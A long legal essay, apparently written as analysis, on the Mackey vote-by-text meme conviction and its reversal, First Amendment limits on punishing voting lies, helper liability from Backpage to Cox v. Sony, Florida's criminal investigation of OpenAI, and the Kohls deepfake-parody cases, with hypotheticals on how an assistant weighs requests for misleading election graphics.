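The court held that no rational jury could have found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Mackey knowingly joined an unlawful agreement. It did not find that the images were harmless or satirical. The judges wrote that Mackey "may have had an individual objective" of getting people to cast votes he knew would be invalid, and they noted that the jury had not believed his more innocent explanation. They assumed without deciding that section 241 covers lies about how to vote, because the prosecution's case failed either way.

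The decision is therefore poor support both for the claim that courts regard such memes as lawful jokes and for the claim that a court found Mackey had tried to cheat voters.

### The evidence piece by piece

Prosecutors had to show both that Mackey wanted to stop people from voting and that he had agreed with others to do it. Most of their evidence supported only one of these claims.

Mackey belonged at various times to three private Twitter groups in which Trump supporters planned what to post. On 26 September, someone in one of them, called Madman #2, shared a fake advertisement about voting through social media in the Brexit referendum and asked whether the group could make something similar for Clinton. Mackey was a member that day but denied seeing the message. He had left by mid-October, when the group worked out designs and dates.

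Mackey was still in another group, the War Room, when its members posted twelve relevant messages, two within a minute of each other on 29 October and ten within twenty minutes the next day. The group received more than 600 messages a day, Mackey said he had muted it, and he had posted nothing there for two weeks. His membership showed that he could have learned of the plan, but not that he did. The court accepted that silence is no defence in itself. If a group plans a terrorist attack and a silent member then helps carry it out, a jury may well infer that he had joined the plot. But Mackey had posted images much like others already circulating in public.

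The prosecutors' best evidence that Mackey had read the messages concerned another topic. He had used the hashtag #DraftOurDaughters, which attacked Clinton's position on the military draft, in 39 tweets at about the time the War Room was discussing it, and he appeared to admit having seen those discussions. The prosecutors argued that he habitually read the group's messages without commenting and then posted on its themes. The court said that reading up to ten messages on two days was weak evidence that he had read twelve others on different days.

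Mackey testified that he downloaded his two images from 4chan, a public message board, and the prosecutors did not dispute this. His source weakened the case for an agreement, because he didn't need the War Room to supply the images or the idea. But it is weak evidence about his purpose, since someone who finds a false notice can be as eager to deceive people with it as the person who designed it.

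The court compared Mackey's case with two of its earlier cases. In one, a courier had taken sole custody of valuable drugs, which a gang would be unlikely to entrust to an outsider. In the other, suspected Mafia members had given the authorities false explanations for a gathering in Apalachin, New York, but each could have decided to lie without consulting the rest. The court thought Mackey's case was more like the second. According to the Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Challenging the Government's Proof of Conspiratorial Intent, Part I*, circumstantial evidence has to rule out a plausible alternative in which the defendant acted independently.

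Mackey added #ImWithHer, a Clinton slogan, to both tweets. Prosecutors pointed out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2024) that this would put the pictures in front of people searching for genuine news of her campaign. The hashtag is good evidence of the audience he wanted, but he would have wanted that audience whether he hoped to deceive Clinton's supporters or to annoy them. Mackey testified that he wanted to "rile up" her campaign and the media, and that he thought anyone would know you can't vote from home. The hashtag also didn't appear in the War Room's twelve messages, which counted against there having been an agreement.

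Other details pointed away from an intent to deceive. Mackey's profile picture showed a "Make America Great Again" cap, and the post he retweeted included #MAGA. The court considered that hashtag "fundamentally at odds" with a purpose of deceiving Clinton supporters. This is persuasive for a reader who looks closely, but less so for one who glances at the picture or gets a copy from a friend without the surrounding tweet. The copied logo, typeface and small print suggest that somebody wanted the pictures to pass as real. They are primarily evidence of the designer's intent, and are evidence of Mackey's only because he chose the pictures.

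The strongest evidence of Mackey's own purpose was his earlier remarks. He had written that a small fall in black turnout would help Trump to a landslide, had called black people "gullible" in a private message, and had suggested spreading memes in black social media spaces to discourage voting. He therefore had a reason to want people to believe the pictures and apparently thought that some would, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony that everybody would see through them. But he had the same motives, prejudice and a wish for low turnout, when he posted a great deal of material that prosecutors conceded was lawful. The remarks were also not evidence that he had made an agreement with the War Room.

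After Twitter suspended him, Mackey opened a new account and tweeted a picture of a CNN story about one of the memes, with a caption joking about how it feels when you "haphazardly" post a meme and it ends up on CNN. He shared the joke in the War Room when he rejoined on 4 November, and thanked the members for welcoming him back. The prosecutors saw a conspirator celebrating with his friends, but someone who had acted alone and was surprised by the attention could have made the same joke. The joke isn't strong evidence of innocence either, because someone who has just been caught has good reason to make light of what he did.

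A cooperating witness known as "Microchip" had the clearest purpose of anyone in the case. He pleaded guilty and testified that he had hoped Clinton voters would see his own posts and "vote incorrectly". But he had never met Mackey and did not claim to have spoken to him. The court observed that other people might have shared the same memes as satire, or because they believed them and wanted to tell others. Identical posts can come from people with different intentions, and Microchip's messages and confession distinguished him from the rest.

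### A similar post aimed at Trump supporters

On the morning of the 2016 election, the comedian Kristina Wong tweeted a video of herself in a red Trump cap, surrounded by Trump signs, urging Chinese Americans and other people of colour to vote for him. Her caption told them to skip the lines and text in their votes, or to "vote tomorrow on Super Wednesday!" Binion (2023), in *He's Going to Prison for Twitter Trolling. That's Not Justice*, reported that she had not been charged and argued that neither she nor Mackey should have been.

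Some of the circumstances suggest a joke. Wong is a comedian who appeared on camera under her own name, "Super Wednesday" is a silly phrase, and the caption as Binion quotes it gave no number to text. But she posted on election day, when there was little time for a correction, and anyone who followed her advice to vote the next day would have lost their vote. Investigators also had months of Mackey's writing, while the public record of Wong's intentions is more or less one post.

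One reason for treating them differently is that a person who posts alone does not break Section 241. That doesn't answer the complaint that prosecutors chose whose messages to search for a conspiracy. An assistant can avoid this problem by giving the same answer to requests for either post, whichever party's voters would see it.

### Whether the law should punish lies about how to vote

The U.S. Supreme Court has addressed such lies only in passing. *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) concerned a state ban on wearing political badges and clothing in polling places. Officials had applied it to buttons reading "Please I.D. Me", although Minnesota did not require voters to show identification, and the state argued that the buttons were designed to confuse people. The Court struck down the ban because it did not make clear enough what counted as "political". In a footnote, the Court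 said it did not doubt that a state "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The ban was not aimed at such messages, so the Court did not have to decide how a law against them should be written. Its remark covers only messages *intended* to mislead, not honest mistakes.

Supporters of punishment argue that a lie about how to vote differs from other political falsehoods. A false story about a candidate may change how someone votes, but a person who wrongly believes she has voted by text loses her vote altogether. The government made this distinction when it defended Mackey's conviction on appeal. In a brief described by Protect Democracy, the law professor Richard Hasen argued that the First Amendment allows punishment for intentional lies about voting procedures. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which also filed a brief,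 said that "trying to fool people into losing their vote is not protected speech" and stressed that the memes had targeted black voters.

The line is not always clear. Jurecic recounts that one of the appeal judges asked about a false report, on the morning of an election, that a candidate had died. Such a report would keep the candidate's supporters at home without telling them anything false about how to vote. The government's lawyer conceded that this might be a "gray area".

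Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, agreed that narrow bans on knowing lies about voting procedures are probably constitutional, but thought section 241 was the wrong law. In *Amicus Brief Related to the Mackey "Vote-by-Text" Meme Prosecution*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued that if "injure" covers anything that makes voting less likely, it could cover lopsided opinion polls, which are true but can depress turnout. He also noted that the Justice Department had written in its 2017 manual that no federal criminal statute directly prohibited giving the public false information about matters like the date of an election. Congress has considered bills to fill the gap but has not passed one.

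Even a narrow ban may fail in court. Minnesota prohibits people from spreading information within 60 days of an election only if they know it is materially false and intend it to prevent someone from voting. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction protecting a group that wanted to say that people convicted of felonies cannot vote until they complete their sentences. A state statute allows them to vote once they leave prison, but the group believes that the state constitution does not. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, read the *Mansky* footnote as allowing bans only where they otherwise satisfy the First Amendment. He wrote that false statements about voting have never been a category of unprotected speech, and that Minnesota could have told the affected voters their rights instead of threatening the group with prosecution.

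The Clinton campaign's response in 2016 gives this argument some support, because its automatic reply reached nearly everyone who texted. But that worked only because people had to contact a number whose owner was willing to help. A notice that tells people to come back tomorrow gives nobody a similar chance to correct them, and a correction that arrives the next day is too late for them to vote. The group in Minnesota was also arguing about a disputed point of law, whereas nobody seriously claims that Americans could vote for president by texting 59925.

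### Four requests for one graphic

Suppose that a week before a county election, a user asks an assistant for a graphic that reads "Skip the line! Vote for Dana Reyes from home", with a keyword to text to a five-digit number. The county doesn't allow voting by text. A detail in the request is evidence of intent to deceive only if people with that intent ask for it more often than other people do. Bright colours, for example, aren't evidence of it, because they appeal to everyone.

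A user who gives no explanation may be a teacher, a journalist illustrating a story about hoaxes, a Reyes supporter who wrongly believes the county has introduced text voting, or someone who wants Reyes to lose, and the lack of explanation doesn't show which. The assistant can say that nobody can vote by text in the county and offer a correct graphic about polling places and hours. A supporter who was mistaken will probably be grateful. If the user replies that he knows the claim is false and wants the graphic anyway, he has ruled out a mistake but still hasn't said what the graphic is for.

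The user may say the memes are for a media-literacy lesson. This reason is plausible but easy to invent, so it should shift the estimate of intent only a little. What the user asks for next may be more informative. A worksheet on the clues that reveal the hoax fits a lesson better than a Spanish version sized for phones and due by Monday night, although a teacher might have Spanish-speaking pupils. The user's reaction to the offer of a "classroom example" label, like the one for the closed polling place, is better evidence. Most teachers will accept the label. Some will object that it spoils the exercise, which is a fair complaint and doesn't show that they are lying. They could use Mackey's pictures instead, which the court reproduced in its opinion and which concern an election that is over.

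In the obvious parody version, the user wants a poster telling Reyes voters to shout their choice into a toaster, which will forward it to the county by Thursday. The assistant hardly needs to estimate his purpose, because nobody can follow the instruction and lose a vote by mistake. But calling something a parody doesn't make it one. Mackey described his memes as a kind of joke post, but they contained a plausible instruction and a number that accepted texts. If the user asks the assistant to drop the toaster and make the poster "a bit more realistic", he is asking for a false voting instruction without the joke.

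A volunteer for Reyes's opponent asks for the text-to-vote graphic in Reyes's colours, with her logo and a line saying that her campaign paid for it. This raises the estimated likelihood of deceptive intent more than any other detail, because a false sponsor is useful mainly if readers believe it. It still isn't conclusive, since someone on Reyes's own staff might want the same picture for a warning about fakes. But that person would welcome a large "FAKE" stamp to make the warning unmistakable, and the stamp would ruin the picture for anyone hoping to fool Reyes's voters.

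### Declining whatever the purpose

An assistant could avoid these estimates by following a flat rule to decline to make any believable false voting instruction. The rule is mostly right, but it can't be justified by saying that making one is always at least reckless, because for many users it isn't. A teacher who shows the picture on a classroom screen, explains it and deletes the file is not reckless, since she runs almost no risk and has a good reason for it. Even Mackey would have been negligent at worst if he had truly believed that everyone would recognise the joke, because he would not have been aware of the danger. The jury didn't believe him, but an assistant might meet someone who could honestly say the same.

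The argument is stronger when applied to supplying the finished picture than to wanting it. Anyone can copy a graphic once it exists, and neither the assistant nor an honest user can control who sees it without the explanation. A voter who follows it loses her vote and cannot get it back after the polls close. Refusing to make an unlabelled version does little harm to honest users, because the teacher can still have a version with a label, the satirist one with his toaster, and the Reyes campaign one with its stamp. The risk is hard to justify when a safer picture would serve them nearly as well.

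Refusing to make a single English graphic prevents very little, since Mackey took his pictures from a public website and anyone with basic editing software can change the words on a poster. An assistant could add more in other cases, such as by producing a fluent translation or a separate version for every precinct. If refusing also meant losing valuable speech, the small effect of refusal might be a good reason to help, but the user can still discuss the hoax, mock it or display a marked copy.

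The rule needs a limit, and the Minnesota dispute suggests where to put it. Dates, polling places and methods of voting are facts that officials set and an assistant can look up. Whether a state constitution bars people on parole from voting is a legal question, and someone can sincerely disagree with the legislature about it. If the Minnesota group asked for a leaflet, the assistant should help it argue that the statute is unconstitutional. It should not write "You cannot vote" as settled fact in a notice addressed to people on parole, because some of them would stay home even though the statute lets them vote. The leaflet can make the group's case and say in the same paragraph what the statute currently allows.

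## When helping makes the helper responsible

If an assistant had drawn Douglass Mackey's picture telling people they could vote by text, he would still have been the one who posted it, and the assistant's company would have been a helper. American criminal law has separate rules for helpers, and prosecutors often have to prove more about a helper's state of mind than about the offender's. One reason is that locksmiths, printers and parcel services sometimes help criminals in the course of ordinary business.

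### Aiding and abetting

A person who aids and abets a crime is guilty of the crime itself, so a jury can convict a getaway driver of the robbery. As Just Security explains, prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper took an active step to further the crime and had the purpose of seeing it succeed. Proof that the helper knew about the crime is usually not enough by itself.

Suppose a customer asks a print shop for 500 copies of a notice with the wrong election date, and tells the owner he hopes people across the river will miss the vote. She disapproves but prints them at her usual price. She knows his aim but doesn't care whether he succeeds, so under a strict purpose test she isn't his accomplice. If she also offers to copy the county seal from an old letter to make the notice more convincing, a jury could well infer that she wants it to work.

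Courts don't always apply the strict test. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an intent to facilitate the crime, but it held that anyone who actively takes part with full knowledge of the circumstances has that intent. It expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal without caring how he will use the gun. The print-shop owner is in much the same position. Mentzer writes in *Reading Minds*, a 2025 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, that courts cite similar precedents for quite different tests, ranging from pure knowledge to true purpose.

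New York has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for helpers who don't share the offender's purpose. Under section 115.00 of the state's Penal Law, a person commits it if she believes she is probably aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, gives him the means or opportunity, and in fact helps him commit a felony. The basic form is a misdemeanour. The print shop's owner has the required belief, and she would have it even if the customer had said nothing and she had only inferred from the wrong date that he was probably planning a crime. But she would be guilty only if the notices helped him commit a felony, and many election offences are misdemeanours.

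The New York offence depends on a belief about a particular person. A company can be sure that a few of its many users will cheat without believing that any one of them is probably a criminal.

### Backpage, FedEx and Twitter

Backpage was a classified-advertising website that the US Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized the site and indicted seven people who had created or managed it. Some charges were under the Travel Act, which requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. The defendants were accused of committing that offence themselves, but the required intent is similar to what prosecutors must prove against an accomplice.

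According to the indictment, Backpage's staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and published the rest. They also coached advertisers on how to reword ads to satisfy the site's rules, capped the number of alerts sent to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children, and pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The editing is especially revealing because a moderator who wanted to keep prostitution off the site would have rejected the whole advertisement. Removing only the offer kept the customer and hid the evidence. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues, and in 2023 a jury convicted three more, though not all on the same counts.

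Prosecutors had less success with FedEx. In 2014 they charged the company with distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so, because it had carried parcels for online pharmacies that required only a questionnaire, not a valid prescription. They alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies even after learning of arrests and convictions. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million.

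FedEx was tried before a judge without a jury, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. The judge had reportedly questioned whether the evidence would show that the company was aware of the unlawful drugs in its parcels and meant them to reach buyers unlawfully. He had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt regularly with the company but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The dismissal fits the view that knowledge and indifference are not enough to make a helper responsible, but it set no precedent, and the government may simply have had weak evidence that FedEx knew which parcels were illegal.

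In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that offering a general service that terrorists also used was not aiding and abetting, which requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

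*Taamneh* may protect an AI company less than it protects a social network. Mentzer points out that the Court decided the case mainly on the principle that people are not usually liable for failing to act. Twitter had left other people's posts up, but a company whose assistant drafts a false notice can't easily call that inaction. Mentzer also proposes a sliding scale, on which courts would require less proof of a guilty mind when the help was substantial and more when it was slight. If courts adopted this scale outside terrorism cases, a company whose product wrote the whole notice would be easier to hold liable than one that merely carried it.

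### What distinguished Backpage from FedEx

Just Security identifies three differences that probably explain why the two prosecutions ended so differently. Backpage gave detailed help with the illegal part of its customers' business, whereas FedEx gave the online pharmacies only the service it gave everyone. Advice on disguising a prostitution ad is useful mainly to people selling prostitution, but anyone can use a parcel service. Backpage also built its business around illegal advertising, while the pharmacies accounted for a small fraction of FedEx's deliveries.

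These are a practitioner's inferences from two cases, one of which never reached a verdict, so no court is bound to use them. They also need some adjustment for AI, because an assistant tailors its help to every user, even on a birthday toast, so detailed help reveals little by itself. Detail is more telling when it serves the wrongdoing, as it would if an assistant advised a user to drop a phrase because the county's fraud team searches for it.

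The federal government's recent statements are consistent with this reading. In an August 2025 speech about digital assets, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. The speech doesn't bind later prosecutors or the states.

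### Cox v. Sony and the civil standard

In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided another case about a general service that some customers used to break the law. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, because its subscribers shared pirated songs. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It had sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies argued that it should have cut off repeat offenders.

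All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, quoted by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), holds that a company isn't liable merely for providing a service to the public "with knowledge that it will be used by some to infringe copyrights". A copyright owner has to show that the company either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. The tailored-service test resembles the Backpage prosecutors' argument about a business built around illegal customers.

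The decision did change the civil standard in copyright. According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), it overturns decades of lower-court rulings that had accepted knowledge as a basis for liability. The majority presented the result as a straightforward application of precedent. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed, although they accepted that Cox lacked the necessary intent. In a passage quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026), they objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability".

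*Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't set the rule for other civil claims, such as a suit by a voter who lost her vote to a forged notice. The Antiterrorism Act, which governed *Taamneh*, has its own wording on knowing assistance. Judges in other civil cases may still borrow the *Cox* majority's reasoning, because a company that serves millions of people always knows that some of them break the law.

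### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is investigating whether the law on helping commit a crime applies to an AI company, in a case unrelated to elections. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Investigators say the accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition to use and when the campus was busiest. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that he also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

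Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites a state law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, meaning as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier said, "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

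His comparison leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. Someone who told a student when the campus was busiest would not be a murderer if she thought he wanted to avoid the queues. If he had already asked her about ammunition and media coverage, it would be much harder for her to claim she suspected nothing, but prosecutors would still have to prove that she meant to help him kill. Nobody has publicly identified a person at OpenAI who read Ikner's conversation before the attack.

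Prosecutors appear to be using the subpoena to identify the people whose decisions mattered. They requested OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, organisation charts for three dates, and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT. In September, Uthmeier said his office was examining how aware executives had been of the crimes and asking, "What intentionality was there?"

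Law professors interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought recklessness or negligence would be a more plausible basis for charges than murder. Such charges would concern OpenAI's own conduct in designing and running the product, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the attack to succeed. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said a strong case would probably need internal documents showing that staff recognised the risk and the company failed to take it seriously enough.

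Just Security describes two cases that suggest criminal liability depends heavily on earlier warnings. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. The state's supreme court explained that the charge required her to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. In Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and charged the distracted backup driver instead. OpenAI's position would be closer to Knoller's if its staff had repeatedly seen ChatGPT help users plan attacks and had rejected an obvious safeguard, but not if they were only generally aware that some users are violent.

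OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. In one civil suit brought by people affected, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues elsewhere that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which a victim's widow says cannot protect its conduct.

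The criminal investigation was still open on 8 September 2026, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), and no charges against OpenAI had become public by early December. Uthmeier has proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek penalties from companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. His office had not said what level of knowledge or intent the law would require, which is the main point in dispute under existing law. WUWF (2026) reported that legislators would not consider a bill before March unless the state called a special session.

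In a separate civil case, Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging deceptive practices and negligence. In September, the state requested a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A judge could grant it without deciding whether anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

### Whose state of mind would count

Courts have not settled whether an AI model can have a mental state in the legal sense, or whose mental state would count if it can't. Uthmeier says that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but that the corporation behind it can be. The Supreme Court held as early as 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, that a company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

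That rule assumes there is a guilty employee. But an assistant can write a forged notice without any employee reading the request or wanting voters to miss the election. A court could treat the assistant as if it were an employee, but would then have to decide what its "purpose" was. The court could instead examine the people who set the assistant's rules, or a reviewer who saw and ignored an alert. One person may know that forged notices are circulating while another knows that a filter has failed, and courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different people knew.

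A civil claim can sometimes be decided without establishing what an AI system knew. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal only had to consider whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its website accurate. A court trying an offence that requires purpose would have to establish that purpose.

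### Three election requests

The differences between Backpage and FedEx can be applied to election requests, though the result doesn't predict how a court would rule. A user might ask how absentee ballots work, including who can request one, where to sign the envelope and when the county must receive it. A forger could use the answer to make a false notice more believable. But the same answer serves every voter who asks, the county already publishes it, and it contains nothing designed for forgery. The assistant should answer, because its role is like that of FedEx delivering an ordinary parcel.

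This changes if the user adds that he wants to know when the ballots will be in his neighbours' letterboxes so that he can take them. An assistant that gave him the dates would be helping someone who had said he planned to commit a crime. A human helper in New York would hold the belief required for criminal facilitation, whether or not she wanted him to succeed. The assistant should decline to help with the theft, but it can still tell him how to vote with his own ballot.

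The assistant does much more work when it writes a persuasive leaflet for Dana Reyes, the candidate for county treasurer. It may choose the arguments, write every sentence and adjust the tone for retired farmers. This help is specific to Reyes's campaign but not to any wrongdoing, and most people who want such a leaflet are trying to win votes honestly. A company that sells writing help to campaigns hasn't built its business around deceiving voters. The assistant's help would start to resemble Backpage's if the user asked it to reword an invented criminal charge against Reyes's opponent so that a newspaper's advertising department wouldn't notice it.

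The third user wants a notice on the Marlow County Clerk's letterhead saying that absentee ballots are invalid unless a notary has stamped them. The county has no such requirement. Here the assistant would be producing a notice ready to use for deception, and a false requirement under the clerk's name is useful mainly to someone who wants voters to believe it. Someone training election staff might also want the notice, but a copy marked "SAMPLE" would meet that need.

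The forged notice resembles Backpage's edited advertisements on the first two points of comparison but usually not on the third, because a general assistant's company earns almost nothing from forgers and would rather not have them as customers. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to prove that the company had the purpose of deceiving Marlow County's voters, even if the assistant wrote the notice readily. Their case would be much stronger if managers had seen a rise in such requests, noticed that the users paid well, and switched off the filter that blocked the requests.

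### Refusing is not punishing

The absence of criminal liability is a poor reason to write the notice. A criminal standard determines whom the state may punish, and an assistant may decline requests that fall well short of it. The print shop owner can turn her customer away because the date is wrong, without proving his purpose or knowing whether her own conduct would be a crime. It would be strange to hold an assistant to a lower standard of care than hers because no jury would convict its company.

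The best reply to this objection is that an AI company's refusals affect many more people than a print shop's. A customer refused by one shop can argue with the owner or try another shop. An AI company applies its refusal rule in every matching conversation, perhaps millions of them, and most of the people it turns away will never explain why they asked. If several large companies adopt the same rule, a campaign without a paid writer may have no good substitute. Many small refusals can then produce the chilling effect that worried the Supreme Court in *Counterman*, even without any threat of prison.

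How much a refusal harms honest users depends on the request. If a million people ask how absentee ballots work and a hundred of them plan to cheat, refusing everyone deprives 999,900 people of an answer, while the hundred can still find it on the county's website. If a thousand people ask for the forged notice, refusing to provide an unmarked version does little harm even if nine hundred of them are trainers and film-makers, since nearly all of them can use a marked copy. A campaign can't hand out a leaflet stamped "SAMPLE", so the assistant should tolerate much more doubt about a user's intent when the request is for a leaflet than when it is for an official notice.

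The scale argument is a persuasive case against broad refusals, but it doesn't justify returning to the criminal standard. New York's phrase "believing it probable" wouldn't work as a general rule for refusals either. An assistant should decline to write the forged notice even when the user is probably honest. It could reasonably explain absentee voting even to someone who is probably dishonest, because he gains so little from the answer.

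A company can also take steps that are more serious for the user than a refusal, such as suspending the account or, as Uthmeier thinks OpenAI should have done with Ikner, alerting the police. A mistaken report could send police to an innocent person's home, so reporting a user requires better evidence than refusing a request, although a company that waited for proof of the user's purpose could be too late to prevent a shooting. The request for the Marlow County notice alone is enough reason for the assistant to refuse, but not to report the user, who may well be training poll workers.

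## Satire and political deepfakes

Someone training poll workers can use a copy stamped "SAMPLE," but a similar label can ruin political satire, which often works by looking or sounding like the real thing. Anyone can now use AI to make a deepfake, a convincing imitation of a candidate's face or voice. The best-known American dispute over whether such an imitation is satire or deception began with a video.

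On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, narrated by an AI imitation of her voice. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, quotes the fake Harris calling herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and saying that anyone who criticises her is sexist and racist. Kohls labelled the video a parody and disclosed that it contained digitally generated material. Elon Musk shared it on X without the parody label or the disclosure, and Mary Franson, a member of Minnesota's legislature, shared Musk's post. Users reposted the video more than 240,000 times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. On 17 September he signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes.

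### Why American law protects parody

The leading case on parody of public figures is the Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print called it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award, holding that a public figure can't recover for such distress without proving a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth.

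In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that political cartoonists often mean to wound, so a rule that excluded anyone with a hostile motive would protect little satire. He also expected jurors to apply their own tastes when deciding whether a joke was "outrageous." The ruling protects a satirist who knows that every word is invented and wants to damage his target, because reasonable readers won't take what he wrote as fact.

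Falwell's case was easy on that point, since the advertisement apparently fooled nobody. A good copy of a candidate's voice is harder.

### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election material with malice during the 120 days before an election. This included images, audio and video that showed a candidate doing or saying something she had not, if a reasonable person would take them for authentic and they were reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her chances. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a prescribed label. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in lettering at least as large as any other text.

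AB 2839 defined "malice" as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. This resembles the standard in *Hustler*, but it doesn't protect satirists, who know that the candidate never said the lines they invented. Only the "reasonable person" test could distinguish Kohls from a forger. Common Cause, an advocacy group that defended the law, relied on that test when it argued that the law didn't affect obviously fake, cartoonish or satirical content. FIRE, a free-speech group, compared requiring a label to making a comedian announce each joke. It also warned that people could break the law by sharing a fake to expose it.

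Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*), and made the injunction permanent the following August. In his final opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden to discourage voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he held that the law was far too broad and discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned deceptive videos only if they hurt a candidate. He also said the state had less restrictive options, such as existing defamation law, fact-checking, or a ban limited to false voting information.

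California argued that lies meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause a legally recognisable harm. Mendez replied that intent to deceive is not enough, because the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies. A stricter mental state alone would therefore not have saved AB 2839. In *Counterman*, by contrast, proof of recklessness was enough because true threats were already outside the First Amendment's protection.

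The state also argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because they did not purport to be authentic. Mendez pointed out that ordinary people had mistaken such videos for real ones, and that California had earlier said a voter could have believed the Harris video. The state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered that video, which helped persuade Mendez that the law was too vague. He added that nobody can say whether a fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders would harm her, since it might please her supporters. The label "would kill the joke" and would often fill the whole screen.

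Mendez's argument against the label is convincing, at least for a label of that size. His confidence in fact-checking is easier to dispute. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes and Grok, which flag misleading posts on X. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs largely because the state had the burden of proof. His order protects only the named plaintiffs, so it doesn't formally stop California from enforcing AB 2839 against others.

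The second law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no appeal decision as of August 2026.

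### The Minnesota litigation

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person it depicts. The 2023 text applies only if the sharer knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Franson challenged this law too. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused them a preliminary injunction without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

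*Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026) treats the same video differently depending on whether it was labelled as parody. Kohls's label told viewers not to take the video as fact, so his post was not a deepfake under the statute. Franson shared it without a label, which the law arguably prohibits. State officials argued that no reasonable person would have believed the video even without a label, but the court disagreed, citing evidence that senior officials, including a governor and a US senator, had thought it realistic. Franson still lost because she had waited sixteen months to challenge a law she had voted for.

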